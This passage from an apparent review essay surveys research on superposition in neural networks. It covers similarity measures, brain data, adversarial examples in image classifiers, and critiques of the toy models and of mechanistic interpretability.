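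Σᵢⱼ Gᴬᵢⱼ Gᴮᵢⱼ / (‖Gᴬ‖ ‖Gᴮ‖)

where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G. The features have dropped out and only their arrangement is left. Centered kernel alignment, another common measure, has the same limit in its linear form.

Three features in a plane are enough to show the effect. System A places them 120 degrees apart, and system B does the same but reverses the first direction. In both systems, a suitable decoder can recover any single active feature exactly. Every overlap in A is −1/2, while two of the three in B are +1/2, so the score is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. If B were instead a rotation of A, the matrix of overlaps G would be the same for both and the score would be 1. So overlapping directions affect this measure, but polysemantic neurons alone don't.

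If two systems each store the same n features along independent random directions in m dimensions, their expected score is about m/(m + n). With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is about 0.09. Yet if only k = 10 features are active at once, k log(n/k) is about 46, well below 100, so compressed sensing could in principle recover all the active features from either system. In simulations, two systems that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than two with identical features, because the identical pair was more heavily compressed. Differences in compression might also explain why larger networks, which have more room for their features, tend to look more alike.

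The proposed remedy is to recover each system's features and compare those. Liu, Issa and colleagues tried this with sparse autoencoders, which represent activity as sparse sums of many learned directions. When the autoencoders were trained on the true features, the features recovered from one system predicted the other's activity almost perfectly, as long as the layer was wide enough for compressed sensing to work. Autoencoders trained only on the activity did somewhat worse but still recovered most of the lost accuracy.

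The evidence from real networks is weaker. The researchers compared layers in pairs of pretrained image models from the CLIP and DINO families. For most of these layers, recovered features predicted the other model's activity better than raw activity did. But they trained each pair of autoencoders to share one code, and the training objective included reconstructing each model's activity from the other's code. The code also had twice as many entries as the layer had dimensions. I would expect some improvement from this setup even without superposition, so I put more weight on the mathematics than on this test.

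Whether this matters for brains depends on how differently two brains arrange their features. Liu, Issa and colleagues acknowledge that some cells, such as those selective for faces, are remarkably similar across individuals and even species. If evolution has led brains to arrange the important features in much the same way, the standard scores will be less misleading than the random model suggests.

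### A three-step program

David Klindt, the senior author of that study, had already set out a broader plan with O'Neill and other colleagues in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). In an image network, the response to a picture of an elephant plus the response to a picture of a pink ball roughly equals the response to a picture of both, although adding the pictures themselves produces only a blur. The paper starts from this observation and proposes three steps for getting from such responses to concepts people can understand.

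1. Show that the network represents the hidden variables behind its data linearly. They rely on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which says that a network trained to classify will do so if training reaches the lowest possible loss and the data meet certain conditions.
2. Use sparse coding to separate the variables from one another.
3. Check the result with tests of human understanding, since nobody knows the true variables. In one such test, people look for the odd word out in a list such as "one, two, three, elephant".

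The steps don't yet form a complete argument. The theorem in the first step assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables. This excludes superposition, which is why the second step is needed. The theorem also assumes dense variables, while sparse coding needs sparse ones. The third step assumes that true features are easier to understand than mixtures of them, and the test can be ambiguous. In "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, except for the assumption about what people find understandable, which they call simple. It seems a large assumption to make about a brain, because there was no evolutionary pressure for features that people can name.

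They also point out that adding features loses information about which ones belong together. The sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same whether the triangle is blue or red. A neuron that responds only to blue triangles would distinguish the two cases, and this is again nonlinear mixed selectivity. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026 as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, so this line of work has passed peer review.

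### Applications to brain data

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find superposition in brain recordings, and an early one, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). They scored directions in activation space by how similar the five images that most activated each direction were to one another. In a 256-neuron layer of an image classifier, directions found by a standard clustering method scored higher than single neurons. The team then applied the method to three datasets of visual responses from brains, found that the conclusions largely held, and suggested that the brain might use superposition.

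Finding better directions than the neurons' axes does not establish superposition in the brain, because the search would succeed just as well if the brain's features were merely rotated away from those axes. In the artificial network, 512 directions scored about as well as 256, which suggests there may be more features than neurons, but a clustering method returns as many directions as one requests. Brain recordings also capture only a small fraction of the cells in an area, so a recording from 200 neurons could seem to hold more features than dimensions even if the whole area had enough dimensions for all its features.

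Later studies mostly use the idea of superposition to improve models of the brain. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) replaced the neurons of image networks with features from sparse autoencoders and found that linear regression then matched the networks to brain responses more closely.

The best application is *Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, NeurIPS 2025), which used functional MRI scans of people listening to stories. Researchers commonly predict the activity of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from word embeddings of what the person is hearing. The predictions are good but hard to interpret, because the embeddings represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and different combinations of concepts can produce the same prediction. Zeng and Gallant converted the embeddings into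 longer, sparse vectors with one interpretable concept per entry. Their model predicted brain activity as well as the usual ones, and its weights showed which concepts each voxel responded to. They could, for example, separate the overlapping regions that represent time, space and number. This is a real gain for neuroscience, but the superposition they removed was in the word embeddings, and the result doesn't show whether the brain also uses superposition.

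The same is true of *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which describes adding a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on recordings from the mouse visual cortex. Other researchers have applied a sparse method called DUNL directly to neural recordings, including signals from the thalamus, the olfactory cortex and dopamine-releasing fibers. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay on the work, questions whether the components that DUNL and sparse autoencoders extract are the true ones.

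### Which way did the influence run?

Most of the influence ran from neuroscience and cognitive science to machine learning. Sparse coding began as a model of the visual cortex, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that researchers had used similar methods to understand neurons there. The word "superposition" was also already in use in cognitive science. In 1990, Paul Smolensky defined it as representing a combination of things by the sum of their separate representations, without requiring the directions to overlap.

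Zeng and Gallant's result has a forerunner from a decade before the toy models, when neuroscientists already had evidence that sparse codes are easier to interpret. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues report that Murphy and colleagues made word vectors sparse in 2012 and found that they predicted brain scans about as well as dense ones. Precision on a test of interpretability rose from 46% to 92%.

Neuroscientists mainly took the argument about similarity scores, which they have reason to care about even if they never look inside a language model. The argument comes from a small group of researchers. Klindt is an author of the 2023 test on brain recordings, the three-step program and both papers on comparing representations. Liv Gorton of Anthropic is also an author of one of those two papers, the one with Liu and Issa. Zeng and Gallant's paper is better evidence that the idea has spread beyond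 this group.

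## Does superposition explain adversarial examples?

Changing a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice can make an image classifier label a truck as a car. Szegedy and colleagues described such adversarial examples in 2014. Researchers in adversarial robustness, who study how to withstand these attacks, have since offered many explanations but have not agreed on one. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues suggested another, that attackers can exploit the overlaps that let a layer represent more features than it has dimensions.

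### How small pushes add up

Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But an attacker can change every feature that overlaps with a chosen one, and pick the sign of each change so that the effects add up.

The layer that Ivanitskiy and colleagues constructed, with 50 features in 25 dimensions and overlaps of 1/7, shows how this works. Changing one feature by 0.1 moves the reading of another by only about 0.014. Changing all 49 other features by 0.1, each with the right sign, moves it by 0.7, so a feature that is off can look as if it were on. More generally, suppose the feature directions have length 1 and spread evenly. An attack of total length η that leaves a feature itself unchanged can then shift its reading by up to

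η √(n/m − 1)

The shift is zero when there are as many dimensions as features, η with two features per dimension, and 2η with five.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes their toy model vulnerable to adversarial examples, using attacks up to a tenth as long as the average input. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss, but this worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, where the slope gives no guidance. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, since superposition can remain the best solution however much data there is.

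Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition could also account for three known findings about robustness. Robust networks tend to be less accurate, which makes sense if they have to give up features. They also tend to be easier to interpret, and attacks designed for one network often fool another. But Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition mattered in practice, because adversarial examples had other good explanations. They also briefly tried adversarial training, or training a network on attacked inputs. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the inputs.

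### From toy models to ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made the bolder claim that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions at 30 levels of sparsity. When they repeated the 2022 attacks, the models' vulnerability correlated with their number of features per dimension at about 0.99.

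The correlation alone can't show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because making features sparser changes the inputs as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should, if anything, make the sparse models look more robust. For their main results they used an ordinary gradient attack, adding a little noise first so that the gradient would not be zero. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dropped sharply when the features settled into antipodal pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number.

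Their adversarial training experiment is more convincing because it compares models with the same sparsity. The training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarially trained models drop more features than ordinary ones. Elimadi also made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones, but the design almost guaranteed this result. Weak features never exceeded 0.2 and strong ones reached 6, so an attack a tenth as long as the average input was several times larger than any weak feature.

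The evidence from a real network is much less direct. Gorton and Lewis took versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of various strengths. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its layers and measured how well these rebuilt the activations with a fixed number of active entries. They expected more superposition to make this harder. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than less superposition. But if a robust network's activations vary mainly along a few directions, an autoencoder can rebuild them more easily whether or not the feature directions overlap.

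Gorton and Lewis also found that strong attacks increased the number of active autoencoder entries in the last block of layers from 126 to 351 per image. This fits the idea that attacks work through many small pushes, but an autoencoder might respond the same way to any unusual activations. They acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether the network's robustness changed.

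### Predicting the attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied classification, the subject of most research on adversarial examples. In its artificial task, each input contains evidence for n classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with only m dimensions. Because the rule is explicit, the researchers could check that an attack had changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

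The network is linear. It computes h = Ex from the input x, and the score of each class is the dot product of h with a vector w for that class. Changing the input by δ therefore changes the lead of class b over class a by

δ · Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_b − w_a). The best attack also changes the evidence for other classes, in proportion to how much their vectors overlap with w_b − w_a, which is why an attack can look like random noise.

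Gradient attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. A value of 1 would be a perfect match, and random directions scored 0. The close agreement is unsurprising, because in a linear network the formula for the predicted direction is the slope that a gradient attack follows. It would hold even if the class vectors were perpendicular. Two attacks that do not use the network's gradient matched the prediction less closely, at 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes.

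Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. With 2 dimensions, the network classified 98.7% of attacked inputs correctly when there were 2 classes, but only 11.1% when there were 8. When the width equaled the number of classes, the class vectors became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation for why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when classes tended to occur in pairs. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbors tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotations, and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotations don't affect transfer because the best attack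 depends only on dot products, which rotation preserves.

The team then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the changed pixels pushed the model toward each class with the strength predicted from the overlaps. They left out the original class and the target class, which would match trivially. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In one attack that changed the model's classification from truck to car, the pixels also pushed it toward "ship" and away from "horse".

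These correlations describe how an attack spreads over the classes, not why the network is vulnerable. With 10 dimensions for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, the class vectors were nearly perpendicular, yet the network classified only 13.8% of attacked images correctly, compared with 11.5% for a network with 2 dimensions. The 10-dimensional network was far more accurate on clean images, at 89.1% against 57.6%, so attacks overturned a larger share of its correct answers.

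Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that narrow layers do not simply make a network worse at everything. Accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs rose and fell with accuracy on clean ones, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. But the same figures show that attacks can work even when classes don't share dimensions at the output. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability and leave open whether it is necessary.

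### When robust networks gain features

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated pᵢ, the share of the autoencoder's total activation that belongs to its feature i. The effective number of features is then

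F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares of the activation, the effective number of features, F, is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The measure of superposition in a layer is F/m, where m is the number of neurons. In toy models, where the researchers could check the answer, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

Adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features in small image classifiers with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in those with ten. Network size also mattered. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add features for defense when they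 have spare capacity and prune them when they don't.

This is good evidence against a universal reduction, but it doesn't refute the link between superposition and vulnerability. F measures how evenly activation is spread over features, but not the overlaps between their directions, which an attacker uses. A layer with many spare neurons can also double its effective features and still have fewer features than neurons, so it is not in superposition by the researchers' own definition. Bereska and colleagues say the causal connection remains open. They also cannot explain why moderate adversarial training sometimes adds features while stronger training removes them.

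The studies disagree partly because they measure different things:

| Study | Measure of superposition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Features per dimension, from the weights | Requires known features |
| Gorton and Lewis | The same in toy models; autoencoder error in ResNet18 | Error can fall for other reasons |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Classes per dimension and overlaps between class vectors | Covers only the end of the network |
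| Bereska and colleagues | Effective number of autoencoder features per neuron | Ignores overlaps |

In ResNet18, autoencoder error suggests that robust versions have less superposition, while the effective number of features suggests that some of their layers have more. The two results come from networks trained on different sets of photographs, and both measures depend on how well sparse autoencoders recover features.

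### What robustness researchers made of it

Most of this work comes from interpretability. Gorton and Lewis were at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presented their paper at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Bereska had co-written a review of that field. The group around Stevinson, at Imperial College London, works on both interpretability and robustness. Two of its members, Melih Barsbey and Tolga Birdal, also worked on *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025). That paper explains vulnerability without relying on superposition, arguing that networks that are easy to compress concentrate their strength in a few very sensitive directions. The 2022 paper also had a link to robustness research, because its co-author Martin Wattenberg had helped write *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which traced adversarial examples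 to high-dimensional geometry.

Ilyas and colleagues gave the best-known older explanation in a 2019 paper whose title Gorton and Lewis adapted. They argued that classifiers rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the correct label but that tiny changes can destroy. Their most striking evidence came from training a network on attacked images labeled with the attacker's target class. The labels looked wrong to people, but the network then did well on ordinary images, which is hard to explain if attacks are meaningless errors. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack works by slightly activating many useful features, so another network can learn from it. Stevinson and colleagues see the two explanations as complementary, because the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

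Robustness researchers show little sign of having adopted superposition as a standard explanation. ICML 2026 did accept the paper by Stevinson and colleagues. But *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists linearity, non-robust features, decision boundaries and high-dimensional geometry as the existing theories, and omits superposition. Ganguli knows the toy models, which are on the reading list for the Stanford course.

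Their own explanation concerns the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. Natural images of any one class vary in only about 20 dimensions, while the images that a standard network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060. This set fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions.

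Overlapping features might help make these sets so large, but they could be large without any overlap, because the label "cat" places few conditions on 3,072 pixel values. The artificial task avoids this problem because its rule gives a correct answer for every possible input, and a wide enough network can learn the whole rule. A classifier of photographs learns only from natural images, and its training doesn't determine how it should treat other inputs. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples in controlled settings, but nobody has shown that real networks would be robust without it.

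## Who stayed skeptical of the toy model, and why?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli left superposition off their list of theories of adversarial examples without saying why. They may have considered it wrong or irrelevant, or may not have thought of it. The written objections come mostly from interpretability researchers, who often use small models of their own.

### Real features are correlated

The 2022 toy model stores invented features, which are sparse and independent in most of the experiments. Elhage and colleagues recognized that independence was unrealistic, called correlations "essential for understanding superposition in the real world" and ran some experiments with them. Prieto and colleagues, who also work on interpretability, think those experiments left out the most important case. The 2022 experiments correlated features in pairs, and a network that used such a correlation could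 no longer tell the two features apart. In real text, the frequencies of many words vary together in a few broad patterns, and a network can use those patterns to help reconstruct the individual words.

The simplest example has two features that are always equal, stored in one dimension, with both directions set to 1/√2. The network's estimate of the first feature is ½x₁ + ½x₂. Half of this is the feature's own signal and half is interference, and because x₁ equals x₂, the sum is exactly right. More generally, if n features vary in only m independent ways, the best linear network rebuilds all of them perfectly, and the interference on feature i is

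(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

This is the part of the signal that the feature's own direction, being shorter than 1, fails to supply.

Short directions also keep the weights small. If the network treats interference as noise, each feature it represents needs a direction of about length 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly n. In the linear solution, they add up to only m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenth as much, so weight decay favors the linear solution.

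Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network reproduced the circle, as a linear network does. Between six and ten dimensions, it arranged the features in antipodal pairs, as in "Toy Models of Superposition". With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

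Both mechanisms operate in their network trained on Wikipedia. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly separate dimensions, and the network barely reconstructs any of them when the word appears alone. Related words in the same passage compensate for this. In 81% of the test passages that contain "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better in context than alone. A ReLU with a negative bias prevents false positives for the band in passages that merely look similar.

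In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain half the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. The 2022 paper's account, in which a ReLU filters out interference, therefore still fits most of the words the network stored, but not the most common ones.

The common words may not be in superposition at all in the original sense. Elhage and colleagues used a linear network as their example of a model without superposition. Prieto and colleagues accept that, by their own definition, even principal component analysis, a standard linear method for summarizing correlated data, can be a form of superposition. A linear decoder recovers 98% of the variance of the twelve months in their network, so the nonlinearity that made the 2022 result interesting is hardly needed to recover them.

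Geometric patterns can also arise without superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. No two cities were correlated in the data, but the network's representations of them formed a map. The network had stored each city's coordinates, and plotting two coordinates against each other makes a map whether or not any features share dimensions. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the team kept only the directions in the representations that carried the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

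The sparsity assumption is less restrictive than it looks. In Redwood Research's variant of the toy model, which Scherlis and colleagues presented in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, E[x⁴]/E[x²]², which is 3 for a normal distribution. Shi and colleagues explain that above 3, moderately important features share dimensions, while below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is active with probability p, at a strength spread evenly between −1 and 1, has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, so sharing can be useful in this model even when features are active on up to 60% of inputs. But the model often packs features into one large block where the network in *Toy Models of Superposition* forms small polytopes, which is another reason not to expect the polytopes in real networks.

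None of this refutes superposition, since the network trained on Wikipedia still represented more words than it had dimensions.

### Neurons can mix features when there is plenty of room

Elhage and colleagues attributed polysemantic neurons to a shortage of dimensions. In October 2022, Scherlis and colleagues noted that such neurons can have other causes. The best-developed alternative is incidental polysemanticity, in which neurons come to respond to several features by accident, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this with a variant of the toy model in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). They are also concerned with interpreting networks, although their subtitle uses the neuroscience term "mixed selectivity".

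Their network has at least as many neurons as features, no bias, and a training penalty that pushes the hidden activations to be sparse. Exactly one feature is active on each input, at a strength of 1. The loss is then

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lengthens Wᵢ by increasing each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate. Ignoring constant factors, weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as Wᵢ approaches length 1, until the feature is left with a single neuron, usually the one that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

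Two features start out with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both of them lose the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output hides the overlap, and nothing in the training separates them. Half of the collisions are harmless in this way, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

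n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives an expected 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, and still 4 out of 4,096. Training runs across this range agreed well with the formula. The expected number would fall below one only with more than 16,000 neurons.

Features that interfere harmlessly form an antipodal pair, like the [1, −1] pair in the smallest toy model. Their directions overlap and a decoder can recover both, so they meet Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition even in a layer with more dimensions than features. Polysemantic neurons and overlapping directions are therefore not enough to prove that a layer holds more features than dimensions. Proving that requires counting the features a decoder can recover.

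The demonstration relies on artificial conditions. A commenter on the team's preliminary forum report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, predicted that the effect would mostly disappear if features were sometimes active together, because sharing a neuron would then cause errors. The team agreed that the result depends on features not being active together, but thought this assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide. They also acknowledged that networks are seldom trained with a sparsity penalty like theirs, but showed in the later paper that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

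If incidental polysemanticity is common, it changes what one should do about polysemantic neurons. Widening a layer until it has a dimension for every feature removes the need for superposition, but accidental sharing persists until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features. A change in training, however, might separate accidental pairs without extra width. The forum report suggests duplicating a shared neuron, adding a little noise to each copy and training a bit longer, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

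*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves at the University of Amsterdam, lists two other alternatives to accidental sharing. One is the rotation that Elhage and colleagues already described, in which perpendicular feature directions don't line up with the neurons. The other is redundancy. When training adds noise, for example by randomly switching off neurons, a network can protect a feature by spreading it over several neurons, which then respond to other features as well. Bereska and Gavves still adopt superposition as their working hypothesis. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

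Some neurons may only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) concerns neurons that seem to respond to several concepts because the inputs share a word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may be detecting the word, and a measure that counts concepts would wrongly treat this as superposition. People are also quick to see patterns in the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote that study before he worked on the toy models.

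The best defense of the 2022 account is that features can share neurons both out of necessity and by accident, as Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge. If a language model has far more features than neurons, some features have to share neurons, and accidents only add to the sharing. But whether language models have that many features is disputed.

### Did any network compute in superposition?

Even if a layer can store 100 features in 50 dimensions, it may not be able to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Elhage and colleagues offered the absolute-value network as an example of computing in superposition, but Newgas describes the 2022 setups as having "largely trivial computation". Newgas also objects that the hidden layer in these setups is narrower than the input, which makes it hard to separate the effect of storing features in too few dimensions from that of computing with too few neurons.

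A dispute among interpretability researchers over a later test began in 2025. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, co-wrote all three of the main papers. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into understandable parts. A network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the others has an average squared error of 0.083 per feature, counting only inputs on which the feature is active. The trained network had a lower error, so it appeared to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

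Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an accident in the setup. The network first wrote its inputs along 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection then carried this vector around the neurons and added it to their output. The target was ReLU(x) + x, and the residual connection was there to supply the x. But random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so reading the inputs back gives EᵀEx instead of x, where the columns of E are the random directions. The neurons had to make up the difference, so their real task was

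ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The off-diagonal entries of M are the overlaps between the random directions with their signs reversed, and are typically about 0.03 in size. The answers the network was trained to give therefore included interference from the embedding.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. A network trained with the mixing term returned to the naive solution's loss as soon as they continued training it without the term. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point, and the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions associated with M's largest eigenvalues. These tests are strong evidence that the network was exploiting the mixing. The "probably" in the title is still appropriate, because a solution the team built by hand from M did not match the trained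 network's loss. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing term. Under squared error, the network still learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. If ignoring a feature gives an error of 1, a network that ignores half the features and computes the others perfectly has an average loss of ½ under both losses. A network that makes the same error on every feature improves on this under squared error only if that error is below 0.71, but under the fourth power it can have an error of up to 0.84. The fourth power therefore makes it easier for a network that computes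 every feature imperfectly to achieve the lower loss.

With the new loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well for every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To check that these sets identify the features, they copied the activation values produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output was then the strongest. Given the sets, three numbers closely describe the weights: one weight for neurons in the set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. A network built this way has a loss 1.13 times that of the trained one, while the naive solution's loss is about 28 times as high.

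This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, and the sets of neurons resemble the random ones in the proofs of Hänni and colleagues. The match isn't exact, since the network's outputs are about 81% of what they should be, because scaling them down limits interference with inactive features. Language models train on neither squared nor fourth-power error, so the experiment doesn't show which solution their training leads to. There is a little evidence from larger models. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in particular features, as a network computing in superposition would need to do over many layers.

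Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that until very recently there were no toy models in which computation in superposition arose through training. Their claim leaves out the 2022 absolute-value network, and they don't say what they think is wrong with it. Bhagat and colleagues didn't test that network, so their negative result applies to its successor.

### Old ideas under new names

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history lends some support to the complaint that the mechanistic community ignored earlier work on language models. Language researchers had been using sparse codes to interpret word vectors since at least 2018, and had already argued about whether it makes sense to study neurons one at a time. They had also learned to distrust probes, after several teams found that, without proper controls, a probe could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.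 Hänni and colleagues later warned of a similar problem with probes and random weights.

None of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote is about the toy models, though. One mocks the reinvention of probing, and another concerns manifolds. Elhage and colleagues had also credited much of the earlier work, so the charge of reinvention fits them less well than some of their followers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the mechanistic community's general reply that its detailed explanations offer deeper insight into what models do. But Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, conceded that the community's efforts to publish at academic conferences had not extended to specialist language venues.

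Saphra and Wiegreffe come closest to questioning the toy model itself when they note that the concepts in a neuron can combine nonlinearly, depending on the structure of the text. They cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who studied recurrent networks that learn to store sequences nonlinearly. If language models did this throughout, an activation vector would not be a sum of feature directions, and the toy model would not describe it. Shi and colleagues reply that superposition requires only that the features in question be linear. This preserves the concept of superposition, but it means that a complete list of linear features might not fully describe a network.

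### The case against the whole program

The broadest objection comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, they argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that studying their smallest parts is the wrong way to understand them. Meteorologists, for example, don't track every molecule in the atmosphere. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce them to an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If that were possible, they suggest, the model could probably have been much smaller. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where the dangers often lie.

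Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a decade of interpretability methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one example, DeepMind researchers took months to find a group of neurons for one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those neurons explained less of the model's behavior. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and want it to get fewer resources.

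The essay doesn't mention superposition or the toy models, so it doesn't explicitly disagree with either. It cites neurons that respond to several unrelated features as one more reason why single neurons are hard to explain neatly. Elhage and colleagues would agree about the neurons, but they expected to find neat explanations in other directions in activation space. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closer to rejecting that expectation when they suggest that a model's operations may not rest on any tidy set of concepts that people can understand. The toy model can't be used to test this suggestion, because its designers gave it a tidy set of features.

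The argument about length is a weaker objection to the toy model than it first appears. Elhage and colleagues pictured a real network as a compressed version of a larger, sparser one, so a full list of its features would be longer than the network's own description. But nobody would need to hold the whole list in mind. Checking a model for deception, however, would require knowing that the list was complete, and here the concern about unusual cases fully applies, because the rarest and least important features are the hardest to find.

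Hendrycks is not a neutral outsider, because the essay recommends representation engineering, an approach he helped develop. Researchers who use it look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and change a model's behavior by strengthening or weakening those patterns. Saphra and Wiegreffe's collection of complaints includes one from the language researcher Yonatan Belinkov, who said the paper that introduced the approach failed to engage with a large body of earlier work. Representation engineers often treat a pattern as a direction in activation space, as Elhage and colleagues did. If the directions overlap, strengthening honesty in a model could also change other features, so interference is a problem for this approach too.

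## What did sparse autoencoders do to the toy models' standing?

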